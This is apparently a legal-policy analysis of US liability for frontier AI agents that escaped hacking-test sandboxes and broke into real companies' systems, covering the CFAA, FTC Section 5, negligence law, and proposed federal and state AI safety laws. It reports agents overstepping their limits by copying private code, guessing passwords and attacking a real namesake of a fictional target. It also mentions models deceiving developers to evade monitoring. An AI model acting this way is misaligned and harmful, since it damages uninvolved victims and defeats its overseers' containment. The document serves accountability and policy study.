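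Other federal crimes have the same difficulty. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of an AI trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing is legal. Spoofing is a felony in which a trader misleads others by placing orders they plan to cancel. The people who failed to catch the agent's error might be negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction, and nobody "knowingly" broke the law.

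The result changes if the shop owner learns that the agent has logged in with somebody else's password and tells it to carry on, because the owner then intends the access from that point. An owner who suspects as much and avoids looking may be guilty through willful blindness. In 2011 the Supreme Court defined willful blindness as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Few users will do this when the agent is dealing with a kettle, but it is more plausible for a business that keeps receiving its competitors' confidential prices from an agent and never asks where they came from.

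### When a developer's model breaks out during a test

The Hugging Face break-in meets nearly every element of the Act's offense of taking information. Hugging Face had not let OpenAI's agents in, and they copied private code and datasets from its servers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

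Ohm's substitution of an employee for the AI agent shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the one missing element, intent, because an employee who did these things would have meant to do them. As Johnson notes, nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or another frontier developer asked its agents to hack these victims or even suggested it. A company is normally guilty of a crime through the acts and intentions of the people who work for it, and Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* observes that an AI is not an employee.

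A prosecutor could reply that the developers did intend an attack, since they had instructed their models to hack something. That argument has some force, particularly for the Anthropic run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. But suppose a bank hires a security tester to break into its network, and the tester mistypes an address and breaks into a dentist's office network instead. The tester intended to enter a computer and had no permission to enter that one, but did not know the fact that made the entry unauthorized. Under the Justice Department's guidance, that lack of knowledge should end the case. The Supreme Court read a drug law similarly in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), holding that prosecutors had to prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized.

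The Morris worm is the precedent that people most often raise against this conclusion. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. Techdirt notes that he was convicted under the CFAA even though the harm was an accident. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the law at that time did not require him to intend the damage. But Morris did intend his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the entry in the test intrusions was unintended.

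Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these intrusions under current law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) likewise reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

### Whether recklessness or willful blindness fills the gap

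A person is reckless if they know about a serious, unjustified risk and take it anyway. OpenAI looks vulnerable to that accusation because its staff received warnings in May and June. But the CFAA uses "recklessly" in only one offense, where it describes the damage and not the entry, so a developer could be extremely reckless about whether its model escapes without committing that offense.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its model might act this way. After a second, third or fourth, Kajunju argued, another intrusion would be at least "knowing". Most of the known test intrusions happened before OpenAI's announcement on July 21, so this argument applies mainly to future ones. Knowing that a model might break in is also different from knowing that it is doing so, just as a car maker can know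 that some of its customers will speed without knowing that a particular customer is speeding tonight. The argument would be much stronger if a developer watched a model use a hole in the sandbox to attack another company, then restarted the same test without closing the hole. A court might then accept that the next break-in was practically certain, and the law often treats a practically certain result as an intended one.

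Willful blindness requires more than ignoring warnings. OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts and blocked the escape routes they knew about, which suggests they were not trying to avoid the facts. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against a developer that switched off its logs so that nobody would learn where its agents had gone. Even then, the prosecutor would still have to prove intent to enter, because the CFAA's main offenses require it and willful blindness substitutes for knowledge.

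Prosecutors also have discretion. TechCrunch, in a passage Techdirt quotes, suggests the Justice Department might be keener to bring charges if the models had hit critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company. But neither fact would establish the missing intent.

### The victim's own claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation and a court order if they suffer damage or loss from a violation and meet one of five conditions, most commonly losing at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts toward that amount, so a victim like Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, should reach it easily. Victims have to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

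In a civil claim, the victim has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than in a prosecution. But the victim still has to prove a violation, which requires the same intent. The supplier in the kettle example could show beyond doubt that the shop owner's agent took its price list and still lose if it can't prove that intent. The hospital could win against the thief, but it would collect damages only if someone can find the thief and the thief has money.

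A further obstacle to claims against AI developers is that the CFAA bars civil actions for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress added those words in 2001, long before AI agents, but a developer could readily cite them against a victim whose real complaint is that the model was badly built or badly contained.

Some scholars would hold a company liable for its AI agent's acts, as an employer is for an employee's. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and that an AI agent cannot commit one unless it has legal duties to violate. At the September hearing, Ohm instead suggested amending the CFAA to let people sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Such an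 amendment would help only if it also removed the intent requirement and the exclusion for negligent design. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Hawley's proposal

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, wants to close the gap in criminal law as well. On October 1 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says the senators introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

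*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes the bill's main provisions. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator, the person or company running the agent, would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

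The published summaries disagree on points that would decide cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would punish "reckless design", which implies that the developer was aware of the risk. Negligence is a much lower standard, requiring only that the developer should have known. 葉's wording suggests that operators are liable only if they know the agent will cause harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes harm, which could mean that operators need only know they are running it. On that reading, the shop owner might be liable. It is also unclear whose recklessness counts, since a court cannot ask what risks an AI agent consciously accepted.

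The bill would change the outcome most for test intrusions. A developer runs a hacking test because it thinks its model may be able to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that capability. The trial would focus on whether its precautions were reasonable. An open internet connection that nobody checked would be harder to defend than an unknown flaw in a package service. If a contractor such as Irregular had set up the test, the court would also have to decide who the operator was.

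### For and against criminal liability

Hawley told the hearing that AI agents are "a product", and that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the harm it causes. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti made a similar point to Tucker with the example of a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. Both are good arguments for making a company pay, but weaker ones for prison, since the law normally reserves its harshest treatment for people who meant to do harm. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

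Tech Policy Press gives a better reason for adding criminal penalties: "damages only move money between two parties". A victim may settle privately or never sue, and the public then learns nothing. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars can also treat compensation as a small cost of doing business. Murphy wants the executives responsible to face punishment too, possibly including jail. Criminal liability without intent has a precedent in the Clean Water Act, which makes it a crime to discharge pollution negligently, but Congress has used that approach sparingly.

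Bailey doubts that an amendment would help. Laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral", he told Johnson, whereas the amendment would single out AI agents. His point has some merit, because an ordinary program can also run out of control, as the Morris worm did. Several of Hawley's Republican colleagues emphasized a different concern, competition with China. That seems a weak objection to a duty to contain hacking tests, since checking an internet connection before a test takes very little time.

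The effect on security testing is a more serious problem. The CFAA has long worried people who look for vulnerabilities in other people's systems, and Bailey helped develop the Justice Department policy against prosecuting those who do so in good faith. That policy does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, discusses a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, prompted by uncertainty about how the CFAA applies to them. Hawley's bill could add to this uncertainty. A small firm that builds an AI agent to find flaws in its clients' networks knows that the agent can hack, but may not know which precautions a jury would consider reasonable.

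Frontier developers might also run fewer tests with the safeguards off. Staying ignorant would not be enough to protect them, because the bill covers those who should have known. Congress could reduce the risk that they test less by naming precautions that protect a tester from prosecution, such as a sandbox that an outsider has checked, a written list of permitted targets and a person watching who can stop the run.

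Criminal liability could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its intrusions only by searching its own records. If those records could send an executive to prison, the company's lawyers might advise against a voluntary search, or at least against publishing the results. A company has no constitutional right to withhold its records on the ground that they incriminate it, but its executives can refuse to testify against themselves. The bill would therefore work better alongside a duty to report intrusions, with lighter treatment for developers that come forward quickly.

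## The Federal Trade Commission and the duty of reasonable care

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and ordinary negligence law can both apply to a careless company that never meant to break into anything, while the CFAA mostly cannot. Neil Chilson relied on this at the hearing when he urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work". White reports that Chilson called Section 5 the chief enforcement tool because it lets the FTC investigate how AI developers protect data. Johnson adds that Chilson wanted more congressional oversight and more aggressive FTC action.

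Chilson blamed the test intrusions on human decisions and said the law can require operators to make such decisions "with reasonable care". Courts apply the same standard in negligence suits. He would add a duty to "reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI" only if regulators found that current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe.

Support for using existing law extends beyond groups that are wary of regulation. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden and often clashed with large technology companies, also wants the government to enforce current law against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

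### Deception and unfairness

The FTC can bring a Section 5 case for deception or unfairness. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. A developer could violate Section 5 by advertising that its hacking tests were cut off from the internet when they were not, if the claim was likely to affect customers' choices.

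Unfairness doesn't depend on what the company said. Since 1994 the law has set three conditions for it:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury

The FTC has applied both grounds to data security since the early 2000s. In 2002 it settled a deception case against the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised privacy to people who signed up for Prozac reminders and then exposed their email addresses to one another. In 2005 it accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain, of unfairness for protecting customers' card details so poorly that thieves could use them. The unfairness charge did not require a false promise. Nearly all such cases end in a settlement, and the company typically agrees to run a security program and let outsiders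 assess it for 20 years.

### What the courts have said

Because companies usually settle, few courts have ruled on the FTC's data security powers. The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and Wyndham fought the case. According to the FTC, the hackers took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required.

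In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a detailed list of required safeguards. It added that after the second break-in, Wyndham should have known that a court might find its security inadequate. OpenAI had similar warnings in May and June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

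LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, had more success. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do or stop doing, so a judge could not fairly punish the company for disobeying it.

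An order requiring a developer to test its models with reasonable care would have the same defect. The FTC would have to be more specific, for example by making the developer check each sandbox for a route to the internet before a test. Specific instructions are easier to enforce but may go out of date quickly, which is what Eric Burlison fears about regulation.

The Eleventh Circuit also said that the FTC must base a finding of unfairness on well-established policy in the Constitution, statutes or judge-made common law. In LabMD, the court found that basis in negligence law. A weak negligence case against an AI developer could therefore weaken an unfairness case, at least in the southeastern states where that court's rulings apply.

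### What a first violation costs

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, though Johnson reported in October that some experts thought it could fine developers by treating their models' hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC usually orders the company to stop the practice, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC said it had broken a 2012 order.

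Getting money back for victims is also difficult. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court for refunds. The agency can still seek compensation after winning a final order, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show if a company had carelessly failed to check a contractor's internet connection.

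Even without a fine, an FTC order burdens a company with twenty years of outside assessments and makes its next mistake much more expensive. But a company that has never been under an order has less to fear from the FTC than Chilson's emphasis on Section 5 might suggest.

State attorneys general can often seek fines for a first violation under their own consumer protection laws. On October 14 a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Private groups cannot enforce Section 5, but some state laws let them bring similar claims. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice".

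### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC had already begun to do what Chilson asked. On September 30 a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks from their products. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation predated OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

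On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source said the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

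The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies promised with what they did. Such a case would avoid some of the hard questions about who was injured, but it would not reach a developer that made no promises about its tests.

The FTC had apparently not sued either company over these incidents by the time of the hearing. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He has also accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. Both views are compatible with Chilson's preference for enforcing existing law over writing new rules.

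Ferguson's FTC has been cautious about acting on harm that has not happened yet. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, saying that the original complaint did not establish a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Ferguson had opposed the case as a commissioner in 2024. The FTC would have a stronger case over the test intrusions, because the models broke into real systems, but a developer whose sandbox failed without harming anyone could cite the Rytr decision in its defense.

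### Unfairness and a test intrusion

The first condition for unfairness, substantial injury to consumers, would be the hardest for the FTC to meet. The known victims of the test intrusions were companies. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, and courts have accepted this, but a large company fits that category less naturally. The agency would have a better case if a model had taken or deleted ordinary people's personal data.

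The injured people do not have to be the developer's customers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against Neovi, whose website let users create checks without properly proving that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used the site to draw money from strangers' accounts. The court held that Neovi had caused the injury even though other people committed the fraud. An AI developer is closer to the harm than Neovi was, because it started the agent itself and no outside criminal was involved.

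The other two conditions favor the FTC. A company can do little to avoid an attack through an unknown flaw, although Google could point out that Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords. Hacking tests benefit the public by revealing what a model can do, but they reveal this just as well with the internet connection closed. The harm should therefore be weighed against the savings from skipping the check, which are tiny.

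### Negligence in four parts

A victim that wants compensation would probably sue the developer for negligence under state law. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by acting unreasonably, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

People generally owe strangers reasonable care when their actions create a risk of physical harm. The duty to protect strangers from financial harm is much narrower, so it is uncertain whether a developer owes any duty to a company it has never dealt with. The victim could argue that the developer created the danger by building a system to attack computers and switching it on. The developer might answer that it could not have predicted which company the model would attack. That answer fails if the exercise gave its fictional target a real company's name, because that company was the most obvious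 potential victim.

**Breach.** Courts often ask whether the burden of a precaution would have been less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a break-in would cost the victim $1 million and that a test has a 1 in 200 chance of causing one, for an expected loss of $5,000. A developer would be negligent if it skipped a $2,000 check that would remove the risk, but it would not have to spend $50,000 on a second barrier. If an agent then escapes from the test's sandbox and the developer changes nothing, the chance of a break-in on the next run may be closer to 1 in 10. The expected loss would rise to $100,000, and reasonable care would require the second barrier.

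Common practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not settle the question. A developer could be liable even if its competitors ran their tests in the same way. Hand rejected a defense based on common practice in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for hacking tests because the practice is young and several developers relied on the same contractor.

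The developers' own publications could help a victim prove breach of duty. A court might well admit Anthropic's statement that checking every connection would have exposed the problem sooner. Courts usually exclude evidence of later repairs, so that companies don't hesitate to make them, but this statement is an analysis of what went wrong, not a repair.

**Causation** should be fairly easy to prove, at least against Anthropic, which accepts that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. A developer would struggle to argue that a break-in was too remote a result of a weak sandbox, because the sandbox is meant to prevent break-ins. It could ask the court to assign part of the blame to Irregular for the open connection or to a victim for weak passwords. In most states, a victim's own carelessness reduces its compensation.

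**Damage.** A victim such as Hugging Face mainly loses the money it spends on investigators, rebuilding machines and staff time. Many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019, the Supreme Court of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when residents moved away from a huge gas leak. It held that the businesses could not recover their lost income.

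The rule exists mainly because financial losses spread without a clear limit. If Hugging Face went offline for a week, thousands of companies that use it might lose money, and a developer could not predict or insure against all their claims. That reason is much weaker for Hugging Face itself, because it is a single victim whose own computers the agents entered. Some courts make exceptions for such victims. In 1985, New Jersey's Supreme Court let an airline sue after a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced it out of its terminal. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a claim by hospital employees whose data hackers had stolen. However, those employees had been required to give their employer the data, whereas the victims of a test intrusion usually have no relationship with the developer.

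A victim whose records a model deleted could argue that the deletion was property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. LaCasse reports that at the September hearing, Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, for serious physical injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. That would help a patient harmed when a hospital's systems fail, but not a company that spent $2 million rebuilding its servers.

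### Objections to relying on existing law

The most common objection is that enforcement comes too late. Morgan Plummer's organization, ARI (2026), joined other groups in a September letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them. One answer is that Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act after a near miss. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. The test intrusions did limited damage, and a prompt case over one of them could make the next developer more careful.

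That answer works less well for a catastrophe. A company cannot pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Chilson's additional duty is meant for this situation, but he would wait until regulators conclude that current law is inadequate. The clearest evidence of that would be a catastrophe, and by then the duty would be too late to prevent it. His proposal would be stronger with an earlier trigger, such as a second serious intrusion by a developer that had already promised to fix its tests.

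Critics also doubt that the FTC has the staff for this work. It had about 1,300 employees in 2024 to handle both antitrust and consumer protection across most of the economy, and Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that he planned to shrink it to about 1,100. Few of its employees are engineers. The FTC can partly make up for this by requiring companies to produce records and by hiring outside experts. The developers and METR have already published much of what an investigator would need to know about the Hugging Face break-in. But if the FTC relies on voluntary accounts, it will learn the least about companies that don't publish much. Congress could give the FTC more technical staff without passing any new rule for AI, which would fit Chilson's approach well.

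Standards also emerge slowly when an agency and the courts develop them case by case. The Wyndham ruling came about seven years after the first break-in, and LabMD had stopped operating by the time it won its appeal, a decade after the exposed file came to light. Companies do not always have to wait for a ruling, since each FTC complaint shows what the agency considers unreasonable, and the Third Circuit counted earlier complaints as part of the warning Wyndham had received. An early settlement with one AI developer could guide the others within months, though no court would have tested its terms.

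In White's account, the FTC itself establishes the duty to mitigate grave risks. If it did so by writing a rule, a first knowing violation could bring a fine, which would fix a large weakness in Section 5. But the procedure Congress set in 1975 requires the FTC to show that a harmful practice is widespread and to offer hearings, and the process often takes years. Burlison's objection to slow rules would apply to this one too. If Congress could agree on a law, it could establish the duty faster.

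## Binding duties for frontier AI developers

Morgan Plummer asked Congress to impose new duties on frontier developers now, without waiting for regulators to decide that current law has failed. Johnson quotes Plummer as saying that Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies themselves". Developers would have to test how dangerous their most powerful models could be in a cyberattack before releasing them. They would also have to report serious incidents to the relevant federal regulators and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards work. White reports that Plummer considered mandatory safeguards the easiest way to improve safety and accountability.

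A developer could break these rules without harming anyone. A prosecutor using the CFAA has to prove intent, and a victim suing for negligence has to prove carelessness and a loss. Under Plummer's approach, a regulator would only have to show that the developer skipped a test or failed to disclose an intrusion.

### Testing before release

A capability test gives a model hacking exercises and counts how many it completes. A safeguard test checks whether the model's protections stop it from helping an attacker. A model that is very good at hacking may still be fairly safe to release if its safeguards hold, and defenders want models that are good at finding flaws. Congress would therefore do better to tie any limit on release to safeguards than to capability alone. This does not apply to models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because users can remove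 the safeguards.

A duty to test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The research model that did most of the damage was unreleased, and it broke in during the kind of test Plummer wants to require. A law that leads to more tests should also set rules for running them safely. For example, it could require that someone check every connection before a test and that someone with the power to stop the test watch it.

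A test also achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Plummer's organization, ARI, asked for the government rather than the companies to set the standards. That month, Senate negotiators were considering a stricter draft that included the power to stop a release, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

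The White House also has a framework for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment, but at first it shared only high-level details with a handful of technology companies. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led a letter asking the government to publish the details. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train its model on them. That reason doesn't apply to the standard for passing, which outsiders need to judge how demanding the review is.

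### Access and protection for evaluators

Independent evaluators currently depend on developers to invite them. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access. A legal right of access would let evaluators do this work without the developer's permission.

White reports that Plummer also wants stronger protections for evaluators, but does not list them. Two would be especially useful: protection from lawsuits over findings published in good faith, and a guarantee that evaluators won't lose access for writing a critical report. Plummer also wants evaluators to monitor the pace of AI development inside the companies, which would require access to internal experiments as well as finished models.

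An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Congress dealt with a similar problem in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2002 it created a board to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Similar rules could apply to AI evaluators, but few organizations can do this work, and a strict ban on selling other services might leave too few evaluators.

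Outside testers can also cause incidents. Irregular was involved in most of the known test intrusions, and the UK AI Security Institute had its own incident with Claude Mythos 5. If Congress gives more outsiders access to powerful models, it should hold them to the same containment and reporting rules as developers.

### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would turn much of what Plummer wants into law. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline on November 19. They released a discussion draft on December 2, the day of the hearing, according to Targeted News Service. Sponsors use discussion drafts to gather comments before introducing a bill, so the wording may still change.

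*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing the most serious risks from its models. Johnson reports that companies would have to publish and enforce their frameworks, and would face civil penalties for violations.

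Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but a company that writes its own framework can protect itself by promising very little. Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules", and her own bill would have the same problem if no regulator could reject a weak framework. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". Those outside reviewers would help most if they could judge whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the company followed it. Government standards of the kind ARI wants would avoid the problem, but only if an agency had the expertise to write them and keep them current.

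Johnson reports that developers would also have to disclose their autonomous research and development practices. In autonomous research, AI agents design and run experiments with little human direction, often to build better AI. This is a security concern because such agents may have access to a company's code, passwords and computing power. They could also produce stronger models faster than staff can test them. Engineers already hand much routine coding to AI agents, so the law would need to define how much independence makes research "autonomous". It would also need to protect trade secrets without letting companies label everything a trade secret.

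The bill would require developers to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. Such a channel could have helped in July, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer. But a channel is a much weaker measure than the access Plummer wants, because a company can answer a researcher's message and still refuse to let the researcher test the model.

The government could stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, shows how this power might work. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to act, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI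 cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Neither emergency power would have helped during the test intrusions unless someone had told the government about them in time.

The sponsors' announcement leaves the most important details undefined. It does not say:

- how large or capable a developer's models must be for the law to apply
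- what makes an incident reportable, and how quickly
- which agency would receive the reports
- how large the penalties would be

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds broad agreement on the outlines of AI regulation but disagreement on key definitions and scope. These issues have often held up legislation.

A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, does define who is covered. It would apply to any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, took the bill from a broader draft described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER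 Act* (2026) states its purpose as federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. Including development matters because companies test their models during that stage.

Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could set stricter rules. ARI's letter asked for the same. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. Developers understandably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws would remove the only binding duties that now apply specifically to frontier developers.

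### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

| Measure | Starts | Duty most relevant to an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
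| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 (voluntary) |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that each must publish a framework covering its risk assessments, internal governance, incident response and protection of unreleased model weights. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any of these developers, and far less for the leading ones, so bad publicity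 would probably hurt them more than the fine.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes that difficult, because it covers only four situations:

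- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Brookings puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the law also counts serious injuries. New York's law uses much the same definition.

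The audits required by Illinois's SB 315 could reveal problems that companies don't report. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit may be slow to uncover a break-in, but an auditor can check whether the company keeps logs, reads them and acts on alerts. In OpenAI's case, this might have picked up the warnings from May and June.

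White calls the White House commitments nonbinding. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the December 31 deadline, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The accord may bring in auditors a year before Illinois does. But it sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and a company could withdraw if an audit went badly. The FTC might be able to bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, which would give the commitment some legal force.

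After reports on how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, the sponsors of the three state laws went further and called on the leading companies to agree to pace the development of stronger models until safety research catches up, with independent checks. The sponsors are Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

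### One intrusion under each set of rules

Google's case is a good test of these rules because the company told the three victims but did not think it had to tell the public. Suppose Google learned of Gemini's break-ins at noon on July 31 and each measure was already in force.

| Measure | Reportable? | To whom, and by when | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | If it were, California's Office of Emergency Services by August 15 | Only through an anonymized annual summary |
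| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | If it were, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services by August 3 | At most through an annual state report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | An auditor might find it later | Only if it appeared in a published audit |
| White House accord | No | An outside auditor might find it later | Only if Google or the auditor disclosed it |
| Plummer's proposal | Yes, if "serious" covers it | Relevant federal regulators, with no stated deadline | Only if a regulator disclosed it |
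| SAFE AI Act outline | Probably | The federal government, with no deadline in the announcement | Uncertain |

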